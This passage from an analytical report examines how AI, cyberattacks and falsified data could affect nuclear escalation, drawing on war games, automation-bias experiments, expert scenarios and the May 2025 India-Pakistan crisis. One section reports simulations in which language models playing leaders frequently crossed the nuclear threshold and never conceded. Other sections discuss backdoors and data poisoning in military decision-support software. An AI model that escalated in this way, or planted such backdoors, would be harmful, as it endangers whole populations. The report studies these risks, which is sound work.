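Many players said they had used the exploit because it was less escalatory than the alternatives, and some expected it to stay covert. But one team in the first crisis ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command. If that team had faced one that used the exploit, a cyberattack meant as a mild step could have set off a nuclear launch, which would be inadvertent escalation. The team intended to tell Other State about its order, and the warning might have prevented the attack. However, this kind of deterrence was not reliable in the game. Having a vulnerability of their own made teams about half as likely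 to use the exploit in the first crisis, but 92 per cent of such teams used it in the second.

The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change what governments do, and if even an extreme weapon had made no difference, that would have been convincing support for those findings. They note that a single cyberattack could stop a country from launching its nuclear weapons only if its nuclear command were highly centralised and had few backups. Real leaders would probably be told about a weaker and less certain exploit.

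### From launch systems to AI

The exploit in the game stops missiles from launching, whereas an attack on decision-support AI would give its users false information or none. The finding about confidence probably carries over best. A government that had planted a backdoor in a rival's warning software would be in much the same position as the teams with only an exploit, and might plan strikes that it would otherwise avoid. Doubts about whether the backdoor still worked might not stop it, since most of the players went ahead despite having the same doubts in writing.

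The restraint of the vulnerable teams is a weaker guide to how a government would act if an intruder had secretly falsified its data, because the teams knew they were vulnerable. A government unaware of the falsification would not have that reason to hesitate.

Even a government that finds the intruder might behave differently from the players. Several players said they had not used nuclear weapons because they suspected the weapons would not work. A rival that can block a retaliatory launch can usually block a first strike too, so a government with this vulnerability gains less by striking first. If the intruder is in the warning software instead, the missiles still work, but the government cannot tell whether an attack is coming. The game did not include that situation, in which a state with few missiles might be most afraid to wait.

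### Threats backed by automatic launch

Some teams hoped that automation would also deter. One planned to emphasise its "dead hand" orders, so that Other State would see pre-emption as suicidal. "Dead Hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system that used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

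*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether threats to automate nuclear launch are believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate would usually be irrational, so that country may not believe the threat. A computer programmed to launch does not weigh the consequences. By activating one, a leader gives up the option of backing down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

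The researchers ran survey experiments on members of the British Parliament and on two representative samples of the British public. All respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in the future and warns NATO countries not to take certain military actions in Estonia's defence. Some respondents read an ambiguous warning, others an explicit nuclear threat with humans controlling the launch, and others an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

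Respondents found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation had a further effect in all three samples, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent" because it sometimes affected the threat's credibility and sometimes its effectiveness. Automated threats could also backfire. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and favour nuclear disarmament less.

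Respondents in the experiments read a few paragraphs and did not have to decide whether to send troops to Estonia, so their answers are better evidence of first impressions than of how a cabinet would act. The experiments also study only the country that receives the threat. They do not test whether a leader would want to give up control of nuclear weapons, although the war game suggests that some might.

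Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to cause accidental nuclear use than one under human control, but the members of Parliament did not. If other politicians share the parliamentarians' view, they may underestimate what corrupted data could do to such a system. The threat of an automatic launch is believable because nobody can call it off, but this also means nobody can report that a warning looks wrong, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The Soviet Perimeter system kept an officer in the bunker, whereas a fully automatic version would depend entirely on its sensors and its communications check, both of which an attacker or an ordinary fault could corrupt.

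### Advice from a machine

In most systems now in service, a person still makes the decision, so much depends on how that person treats the machine's advice. Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as American commanders nearly did with the Chinese cargo ship, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, which would have led to errors of omission.

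People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both tendencies in 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a theory to fit the results.

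People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also mattered. Many of GenAI.mil's users are probably still beginners, and if the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could leave staff more credulous than no course at all.

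Kahn and colleagues later used the same experiment to test the 2023 paper's assumption that soldiers would do this task much as the public does. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small bonus in a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, so results from the general public may exaggerate the problem among officers.

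The reason for the difference is less certain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, and Kahn and colleagues think this training helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part about two years or more after the public did, and chatbots spread widely in that time, so the cadets might have been better judges of AI even without military training. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey is also under much less strain than an analyst who has hundreds of targets to check before morning.

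In both experiments, relying on the algorithm is a mistake only to the extent that the algorithm is wrong, and an attacker can make it wrong more often. Suppose an analyst identifies 70 of 100 aircraft correctly, and the software identifies 90. An analyst who always accepts the software's answer gets 90 right, and one who always ignores it gets 70. If an intruder reduces the software's score to 50, the first analyst also falls to 50, while the second still gets 70. To adapt, an analyst would have to notice that the software had become less accurate, but the published findings concern trust in an adviser whose reliability no enemy has altered.

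A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This suggests that a backdoor would be hard to notice, because people would come to trust the software before the trigger appeared.

### Expert judgement

In a scenario study, specialists work through a possible sequence of events in more detail than a repeatable experiment allows, and judge what could follow. Their conclusions are structured opinion, which is most useful for finding routes to war that no experimenter has thought to include.

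RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) deals more directly with attacks on military AI than any of the experiments. RAND Europe wrote it for the British Foreign Office and analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. Its findings on entanglement and on the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction agree with Acton's work. It also concludes that such attacks may give the attacker an advantage over the defender, and predicts that cheap, widely available tools will let non-state groups take part, giving governments more suspects to consider.

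The RAND report's most original finding is that AI can weaken deterrence even if no one attacks it. If rivals and allies believe that British systems are vulnerable, British defence becomes less credible to both. The war game supports part of this, since teams that thought they could disable Other State's nuclear command became bolder. RAND used its scenarios to illustrate the range of possible effects, but they cannot show how likely each effect is. The report's recommendations include red lines and communication channels with rivals.

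Kunertova (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The study combined published research and interviews with a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars. She concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. But the consequences are greater, because commanders who depend on AI to see and decide lose more when it fails.

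The experts named four hostile actions as the most likely:

- blinding the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft and satellites
- spreading misinformation that software cannot fit into a pattern
- cutting undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' laboratories

They considered people the most vulnerable component of military AI because people are open to phishing and manipulation, can make biased judgements and can lose skills. Data and algorithms came next, and computing power last. The recorded incidents fit this ranking. In both the Minab and Chinese ship incidents, people passed on or ignored bad information without any known interference.

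The audits also support the idea that attackers get into AI systems in familiar ways, such as through weak passwords and careless suppliers. The laboratory experiments suggest that the problems after a break-in are less familiar, because a model trained on poisoned data may have no clean copy to check it against. Kunertova herself warns that complex AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. Whether that is a new kind of problem depends partly on how "new" is defined.

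The workshop also considered how NATO might respond to a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. The participants ranked seven responses from least to most escalatory. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwaves) formed a second group, and participants saw economic sanctions as a tool for the medium term. A nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse came last. Participants also considered it the least probable response and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

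In this scenario the AI belongs to the attacker, so the ranking does not show how NATO would respond if someone corrupted its own targeting software. It is relevant to how a rival would react if that software led to a strike on the rival's territory. The experts thought that governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties, and care little whether AI was involved. By that reasoning, a rival might treat the bombing of an empty depot as a minor incident but not the bombing of a missile base, even if both resulted from false recommendations caused by the same poisoned data.

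Kunertova also describes three possible futures. In the one she considers most plausible, AI gives well-organised armed forces an advantage without making their rivals feel more threatened. In a less likely but more dangerous one, rivals do feel threatened, and some governments come to see nuclear pulse weapons as a legitimate answer to AI. In the third, exaggerated hopes for AI drive an arms race that brings no real advantage. She recommends, among other things, that NATO agree on what would trigger a response and delegate command authority in advance for situations with very little time. The recommendation covers AI-driven warfare in general and is meant to prevent paralysis. Applying it to nuclear weapons would be the step that the war game's researchers found so worrying.

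### Language models as leaders

A war game with hundreds of people takes years to run, while a language model can play a national leader at any time. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that in an early simulation of this kind, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Models of that period, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's framing strongly affected them.

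Payne, at King's College London, used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers through crises over alliances, resources, fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

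| Model | Crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, because a model that plays itself appears twice. Together, the models crossed the tactical threshold in 32 of 42 appearances, or 76 per cent. Payne's scale places a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so the count apparently includes appearances in which a model only made that threat. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

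Comparing the figure of 76 per cent with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis of the war game does not show whether models or people were more restrained. The human teams made one decision in that crisis, while the models made about 16 in an average game. A player with a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 78 per cent chance of using them within 16 turns. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models and experts faced the same scenario, is better evidence that models were more aggressive, at least in 2024.

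The circumstances mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline, and in all of those in games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, testing the model only in games without a deadline would have given a badly misleading picture of how it behaves in a crisis.

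The models made prediction errors that matter for decision support. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 usually threatened more than it carried out. Forecasting from past behaviour worked until the opponent's incentives changed. Even if no one had hacked it, a similar model might give an analyst the same confident but mistaken reassurance that a long-restrained rival would not attack.

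Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the affected side knew that this was unintended. Payne writes in the main text that both all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 began this way, but describes them in some footnotes as the model's own choice. Gemini's only all-out war was deliberate and came on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

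Newer models have superseded all three that Payne used. The three differed so much that it would be unwise to guess whether their successors are more or less cautious. No government is known to be planning to put a language model in charge. A human leader would still decide whether to follow a model's recommendation to use nuclear weapons, and the simulation does not measure how often leaders would do so.

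### False data and the choice of method

None of these experiments and simulations measured how decision-makers respond to data that an enemy has falsified. Players in the cyber-nuclear war game received accurate information about their vulnerability. The automation-bias experiments come closer, because they measure whether people defer to an adviser more than they should, but no adversary chooses when the adviser will be wrong. Payne's accidents change a leader's actions but not the information it receives. The earlier CSIS game varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. RAND's scenarios include attacks on military AI, but present them as subjects for analysis.

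A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Two teams would play against each other, each with an AI system that summarises intelligence. In some games the system would falsely report that the other side was preparing its launchers, and in half of those the players would know that someone might have tampered with it. Researchers could then compare how often each side raised its alert level or attacked, and how the opponent responded.

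Using war games to test whether false data makes nuclear use more likely is difficult because it takes so many players. If false data raised the rate of nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent, a researcher would need about 140 teams in each of two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At five players per team, that is 1,400 people, more than twice as many as took part in the cyber-nuclear game over two years.

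Surveys reach large numbers of people more easily than games do, but respondents are less engaged. When the organisers of the cyber-nuclear game put the same scenario to survey respondents, 73 per cent answered a question about its content correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent of online players. Surveys of individuals also miss how groups change decisions. One player in the game wrote that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" their head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A survey would have recorded the leader's preference but not the group's response. Surveys are therefore better suited to studying the habits of a single analyst, while games are better suited to studying the decisions of a cabinet.

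Language models could play a simulated crisis thousands of times, but they remain doubtful substitutes for human leaders. The games are better evidence of how the models themselves behave, which is relevant where staff already ask similar models to summarise intelligence or compare options. Payne has published the simulation's code, so other researchers could plant false reports in what one side reads and rerun the games with current models.

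## Comparing regional rivalries

Players in the cyber-nuclear war game governed an invented country with an equally strong neighbour. Real rivals are seldom so evenly matched. Rivalries also differ in missile flight times, in what nuclear forces share with the rest of the military, and in whether officers on opposing sides can phone each other. India and Pakistan offer the best recent evidence, because in May 2025 each fired missiles at the other's territory while India was using AI to find targets.

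### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attackers, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, traces what followed. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Over the next two nights waves of drones flew into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars in response. On the night of 9 May India hit at least eleven military sites, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. The two sides agreed a ceasefire the next afternoon, after fewer than 200 deaths.

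The Indian and Pakistani governments both made claims they could not support, and television and social media added more unsupported claims. Clary compared the claims with debris, videos and satellite images. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation in Mumbai reviewed the cyber claims in RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*.

| Subject | What independent evidence supports | What one side claimed |
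|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Three crash sites in India and a possible fourth | Pakistan: six shot down |
| Drone attacks on India, 7 to 9 May | Videos of Indian air defences firing on both nights | Pakistan: no such attacks until the last night |
| Indian strikes on 10 May | Satellite images of damage at most of the airbases India named | India: three radar sites hit as well |
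| Pakistani strikes on 10 May | Missile and drone debris, but no clear damage to Indian bases | Pakistan: major damage at 15 airbases, and part of an S-400 air defence system destroyed |
| A nuclear store in the Kirana Hills | Almost none | Social media accounts: India bombed it. India denies this |
| India's power grid on 10 May | None; Patil calls the story disinformation | Pakistani accounts: hackers disabled 70 per cent of it |

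Pakistan's doubtful denial that it had sent drones probably affected how the fighting escalated. India attacked Pakistani radars on the morning of 8 May in reply to the first night of drones, but because of the denial, the Pakistani public saw this as a new attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should already have hit back. Faulty records could have the same effect without anyone lying, because a government that doesn't know what its own forces did will mistake the other side's reply for a new attack.

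At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman made another odd claim, that India had fired six missiles and all of them had landed in India. Clary found no evidence of this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or may have misread real signs of an imminent Indian attack. Indian missiles did hit the Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's capital, within an hour of the announcement.

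### Cyber operations and AI in the conflict

Maharashtra Cyber, an Indian state agency, counted more than 1.5 million cyberattacks after the Pahalgam killings, of which 150, or about one in 10,000, succeeded. The total depends on what the agency counted as an attack, since a single program can make thousands of attempts in a minute. Patil describes floods of traffic aimed at government websites and malware targeting defence staff. On the other side, hackers sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority, according to Pytlak, who directs the Stimson Center's cyber programme.

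Patil concludes that none of this contributed to the military escalation. He gives an Indian view and blames Pakistan for most of the false information, although he also criticises Indian television channels for broadcasting false reports. A 2025 article in South Asian Voices, the Stimson Center's magazine on the region, supports his main point. It describes the cyberattacks as limited probing and finds that neither state has ever launched a sophisticated cyberattack on the other. It differs from Patil on false information, which it says made a tense situation worse.

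Some of that information was synthetic. Patil mentions a deepfake video of India's foreign minister. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a more alarming case, in which AI-generated audio had a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Its source is another commentary, and Patil's review does not mention the recording, so the case needs better confirmation before anyone uses it as evidence.

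India's use of AI is better documented, though mostly by the Indian Army. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time, told reporters that the army had combined 23 applications into one picture of the battlefield. He said its software used 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements, along with live reports, to predict where gun and missile units would be along the border. He claimed 94 per cent accuracy and said that a human stayed in the loop. The Jerusalem Post reported that one of the systems merged sensor data at the front and did not need a network connection. That would protect it against the loss of a distant data centre, although soldiers at the front might have less information to check its output against.

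Nazir and Imtiaz take 94 per cent to mean that one strike in seventeen could be wrong. But Sahni was describing how accurately the software located equipment, and he did not explain how the army measured that accuracy. Even if the figure is correct, many of the software's reports could be false. Suppose missile units occupy 50 of 1,000 possible positions, and the software judges each position correctly 94 per cent of the time. It would find 47 of the 50 units but also report 57 empty positions as occupied, so fewer than half of its reports would be right.

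A second South Asian Voices article, from April 2026, points out that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look alike to sensors, and that software trained on old records may pick out targets that no longer exist. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-capable launcher could look like an attempt to disarm Pakistan. No public evidence suggests that this happened in May 2025. India's most provocative targets were well-known towns and airbases, which planners could find without AI.

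Much less is known about Pakistan. Its air force opened an AI centre in 2022 and held an exercise built around AI in February 2026, but few details of operational use are public. BASIC, a British research group, calls India's open acknowledgement of AI decision support unprecedented in the region. Pakistan's relative silence could equally reflect secrecy or a lack of such systems.

### What held the conflict back

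Clary argues that both governments calibrated their attacks, even when the other's choices surprised them. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day and said it would stop if Pakistan did. Neither side appears to have sent a manned aircraft into the other's airspace. Their armies exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, and their navies did not fight.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials and officers from the two countries. It finds that most of the escalation was deliberate. Both governments had little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control what happened, which made them bolder with conventional weapons. The gain from pre-empting an attack (B in the model of striking first) was apparently small, because neither side expected to lose its nuclear forces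 within hours. False data would have had to overcome that confidence as well as raise an alarm.

A lack of information may even have helped to end the fighting. Pakistan apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire on the morning of 10 May, before it could have assessed most of the damage it had done. Clary suggests that its leaders may have felt they had restored deterrence simply by launching their missiles and drones. An accurate report that the strikes had achieved very little might have made it harder for them to stop fighting.

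The United States carried messages between India and Pakistan, and the two countries formally agreed to the ceasefire over a hotline between their heads of military operations. That is hard to reconcile with Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that the countries have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name". However, the two officers took four hours to make contact. Pakistan's officer first rang at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his counterpart did not take the call. India says he was in a meeting; Clary thinks the Indian government was probably deciding what to say. The officers first spoke at 1:15 p.m.

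Restraint also depended on how Pakistan interpreted the strike on Nur Khan. The base is just over a mile from the organisation that plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. His study concludes that India stopped some way short of attacking nuclear facilities, but that outsiders cannot yet tell whether Pakistan understood this.

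American officials had become alarmed before that strike. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had intelligence of an Indian BrahMos cruise missile launch and feared nuclear escalation. But debris suggests that India had already used BrahMos missiles two days earlier, so a launch alone doesn't fully explain the alarm. Clary says the Americans may have seen a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. CISS (2026), a Pakistani institute, says that India used dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. That is one side's description, but in a crisis Pakistani officers would act on what they believed about a missile, even if they were wrong about its warhead.

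### How much time is left to check

The distance between two rivals limits how long anyone can spend checking a warning. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated that a ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. According to an article in Scientific American, a radar of the kind India bought from Israel could detect the missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds before impact on the shortest flight.

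Officers must then assess the warning and reach someone with authority to act. No published figures seem to exist for how long this takes in India or Pakistan, so the budget below assumes one minute for each step. The comparison with Russia and the United States assumes the same delays and a flight time of 30 minutes, the usual round figure for a land-based missile between the two countries.

| Step | Pakistan to New Delhi | Russia to the United States |
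|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 300 seconds (Mian and colleagues) | About 1,800 seconds (round figure) |
| Detection and tracking | 110 seconds (Scientific American) | 110 seconds (assumed) |
| Assessment | 60 seconds (assumed) | 60 seconds (assumed) |
| Communication | 60 seconds (assumed) | 60 seconds (assumed) |
| Left to check the AI's output | 70 seconds | 1,570 seconds, or about 26 minutes |

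The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about seventy seconds before it fired. In that time, an officer in New Delhi could glance at a second screen but could not ask an analyst to open the original data. An American officer with 26 minutes could telephone the radar stations, as officers did during the false alarm of 1979.

The comparison changes if a government wants to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land. Suppose deciding, sending the order and launching take ten minutes. The United States then has about 16 minutes to check the warning, while India is almost nine minutes short of the ten it needs to launch, even without checking. A missile from a submarine near the American coast would arrive in much less than 30 minutes, so distance protects the United States less than the table suggests.

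India could do little with a warning that arrived so late, which removes one reason to act on it. *When early warning is no warning* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2004) goes further and argues that early-warning systems have no significant use in South Asia and make inadvertent nuclear war more likely. It proposes that India and Pakistan agree not to install any. A faster AI system would not change this much. If it cut the assessment from 60 seconds to 5, the officer would have 125 seconds to check its output, still too little time to do so thoroughly.

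In South Asia, the more important AI assessments would therefore probably come hours or days before a launch, when software detects signs that the other side is moving launchers or preparing its forces. People have time to check those warnings. But a false one could lead a government to disperse its own missiles, and the rival's software might then correctly flag that movement as a sign of danger.

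### The other three rivalries

The shortest distances on the Korean peninsula are comparable to those in South Asia, but Nazir and Imtiaz emphasise that outsiders know almost nothing about how North Korea makes decisions and that few channels of communication exist. North Korea stopped answering regular calls on its hotlines with the South in April 2023. Because it has threatened in law to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively, a false report about a planned strike on its leadership might be more dangerous than a false missile warning.

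Cyber operations have already taken place around Korean crises. In March 2013, weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, an attack disabled computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. The South Korean government blamed the North but did not retaliate militarily. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. North Korea kept testing missiles, and there is no public proof that the attacks caused any particular launch to fail. North Korea also did not start a war over the report, which is weak evidence that a vulnerable state will not necessarily strike when it learns that someone is trying to disable its missiles.

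Much writing on Taiwan relies on imagined crises. Johnson (2025) describes two in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel, AI systems on both sides recommend increasingly strong responses, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, an American ship's AI mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and strikes first. In both, the software acts, or people follow it, faster than anyone can understand the situation. These scenarios are useful for planning exercises, but they are not evidence that AI would cause a nuclear war.

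The recorded cyber activity around Taiwan is milder. When the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, attackers briefly overwhelmed Taiwanese government websites. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered American infrastructure networks to be able to disrupt them in a major crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, the United States could discover such intrusions during a crisis, when the discovery would be most dangerous. Washington and Beijing have telephone links, but the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

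NATO and Russia have managed such dangers the longest. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and the Viasat attack did not lead to fighting between Russia and NATO countries, even though it affected some of them. But a warning of a missile launched within Europe would leave far less than 26 minutes to respond, and several governments might have to agree on what they were seeing.

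In the comparison below, "not established" means that the named sources do not answer the question. It does not mean "none".

| | India and Pakistan | Korean peninsula | US and China over Taiwan | NATO and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | As little as 5 minutes: Mian and colleagues | Not established; probably minutes, given the distances | About 30 minutes between mainlands, as a round figure; not established around Taiwan | About 30 minutes between Russia and the US, as a round figure; not established within Europe |
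| Nuclear and conventional forces share systems | Similar-looking missiles: South Asian Voices. An airbase near nuclear planners: BusinessWorld. Shared networks not established | Some US warning and communications: Acton. North Korea not established | Some US warning and communications; China discloses less: Acton | Some US warning and communications; Russia discloses less: Acton |
| AI decision support | India, by its army's account: ThePrint. Pakistan, interest but few details: South Asian Voices | US, Maven. Both Koreas not established | US, Maven. China, a system unveiled but not shown to be in service: Bresnick and Probasco | US, Maven. Russia, a front-line system in press reports: Bresnick and Probasco |
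| Cyber operations in past crises | Website attacks, malware and leaks: RUSI, Pytlak | Banks and broadcasters, 2013: South Korean government. Missile programme: The New York Times | Taiwanese websites, 2022: Taiwanese government. Access to US infrastructure: US agencies | Viasat, 2022: Western governments |
| Channels for clearing up a mistake | Military hotline, used in 2025: Stimson Center | Hotlines unanswered from April 2023; present state not established | Telephone links; a call declined in 2023: Pentagon | Washington–Moscow line since 1963; its use in a recent crisis not established |

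The bottom row matters most after an error, and a channel is useful only if someone answers and believes the caller. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile that crashed just over 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls this almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile at another. Pakistan did not retaliate. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and the countries were not in a crisis. The same accident would have been much harder to explain during the crisis of May 2025.

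An enemy could also attack the communication channel itself. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* lists jamming, imitating and discrediting the channel as rational moves for an adversary. A forged apology could be as harmful as a false alarm, because the victim might then doubt a real apology.

### How allies and suppliers spread a failure

All of these states rely partly on foreign equipment. In May 2025 India used French and Israeli weapons, a cruise missile developed with Russia, and a Russian air defence system. Pakistan used Chinese fighters and missiles and Turkish drones. Sahni also accused China of giving Pakistan "overt and covert support". Each supplier adds another place where a fault or an intrusion could begin, and the army using the product may not be allowed to inspect its software.

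Governments that share a model can all make the same mistake. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of Maven for its command staff. Suppose a flaw in a shared recognition model makes it mistake six covered trucks for missile launchers. Officers in Warsaw, Berlin and Washington might all see launchers, compare notes and become more confident, even though their reports all came from the same model. An ally using different software might catch the error, but the others might assume it had missed the launchers.

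Intelligence feeds spread the same risk faster. In December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea announced that they had begun sharing real-time warning data on North Korean missiles. More radars in more places should make a real launch easier to confirm. But if an intruder altered the data after the partners combined them, Seoul could not check a warning by asking Tokyo and would need the original readings from each radar.

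When a satellite service fails, its customers all lose information at the same moment. An army that receives drone video through a foreign company could lose it in a crisis because of a cyberattack, an ordinary fault or the company's own decision to suspend service. Its commanders may suspect a cyberattack even if the company suspended the service. If a cyberattack on a satellite service in Asia spread as the one on Viasat did, both the intended target and an uninvolved neighbour might wonder whether a strike was coming.

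Outside help also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. Pytlak describes how Turla, a group linked to the Russian state, used the network of a Pakistan-based group to spy on Indian targets, which made the intrusion look like Pakistan's work. After malware infected a computer network at India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant in 2019, some analysts suspected Pakistan, while security companies pointed to a North Korean group. If the Indian government had found either intrusion during a crisis with Pakistan, it might have wrongly blamed Pakistan.

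An outsider can also stop a failure from spreading. The American warning to India on 9 May led to telephone calls that helped to end the fighting, even though it rested on intelligence that remains unexplained and may have been mistaken. The outcome might have been worse if the Americans had passed the same intelligence to Pakistan as a warning of a nuclear attack. Clary compares the United States to an imperfect telephone between the two governments, and any error it made would have reached both of them.

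### Where the general theory fits badly

Theories of cyber escalation mostly assume that nuclear forces are ready to fire and that an attacker would want to disable their warning systems. India and Pakistan do not deploy nuclear weapons in peacetime, according to a 2025 article in South Asian Voices, although missiles on submarines are or will become an exception. An intruder therefore has less to gain from a surprise attack on nuclear command. The article calls such an attack unlikely for now because it would take years to prepare and neither country would benefit from causing a nuclear launch. This protection would weaken during a long crisis, as each side assembled its weapons.

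Acton's argument about entanglement concerns shared satellites and networks. In South Asia, the problem seems to come more from geography and missiles. The Nur Khan air base was dangerous because of what was near it, and a launcher was dangerous because it looked like another kind. Separating computer networks would not fix either problem.

Western scholars often describe South Asia through the stability-instability paradox, which holds that nuclear weapons prevent a large war and so make small ones safer to fight. McClafferty thinks May 2025 fits this model, but reports that most Pakistani experts reject it. Pakistan threatens nuclear use partly to deter conventional war. India, which has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, believes it has shown that a conventional war can be fought without nuclear use. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar writing for the Belfer Center, thinks the difference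 between the two doctrines challenges crisis stability. It also affects software. An Indian model trained on May 2025 would predict that Pakistan tolerates strikes on its airbases, while a Pakistani planner might conclude that the next response must be stronger.

One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to begin where the last one ended. An analysis in The Wire, an Indian news site, likewise predicts that it will open with missile and drone strikes and that leaders will have less time. If so, the restraint of 2025 is a weak basis for forecasting.

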